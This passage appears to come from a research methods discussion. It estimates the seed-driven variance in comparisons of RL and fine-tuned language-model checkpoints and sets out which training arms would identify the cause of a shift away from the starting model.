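Results can vary with the random seed in both the RL run and the later fine-tuning. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between separate RL runs and 0.20 between fine-tunings of the same checkpoint on ambiguous data. With 50 fine-tunings in total, the standard error of the average is about 0.10 if they all start from one RL run and about 0.05 if they are split evenly across five. Even with five runs per arm, two trained arms would have to differ by about 0.15 for the difference to stand out clearly. A null result would be informative only if the researchers had said in advance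 how large a difference they wanted to rule out.

If the RL checkpoints and those trained on the model's own answers moved equally far from the starting model, but those trained on a teacher's answers did not, the source of the training text would be the likely cause. A shift that appeared only with RL would suggest that its repeated sampling or its use of wrong answers was responsible. If RL with random rewards produced the same shift, the information in the reward could not be the cause. If all the checkpoints trained on correct answers shifted in the same way, practice in mathematics would explain the change better than RL.
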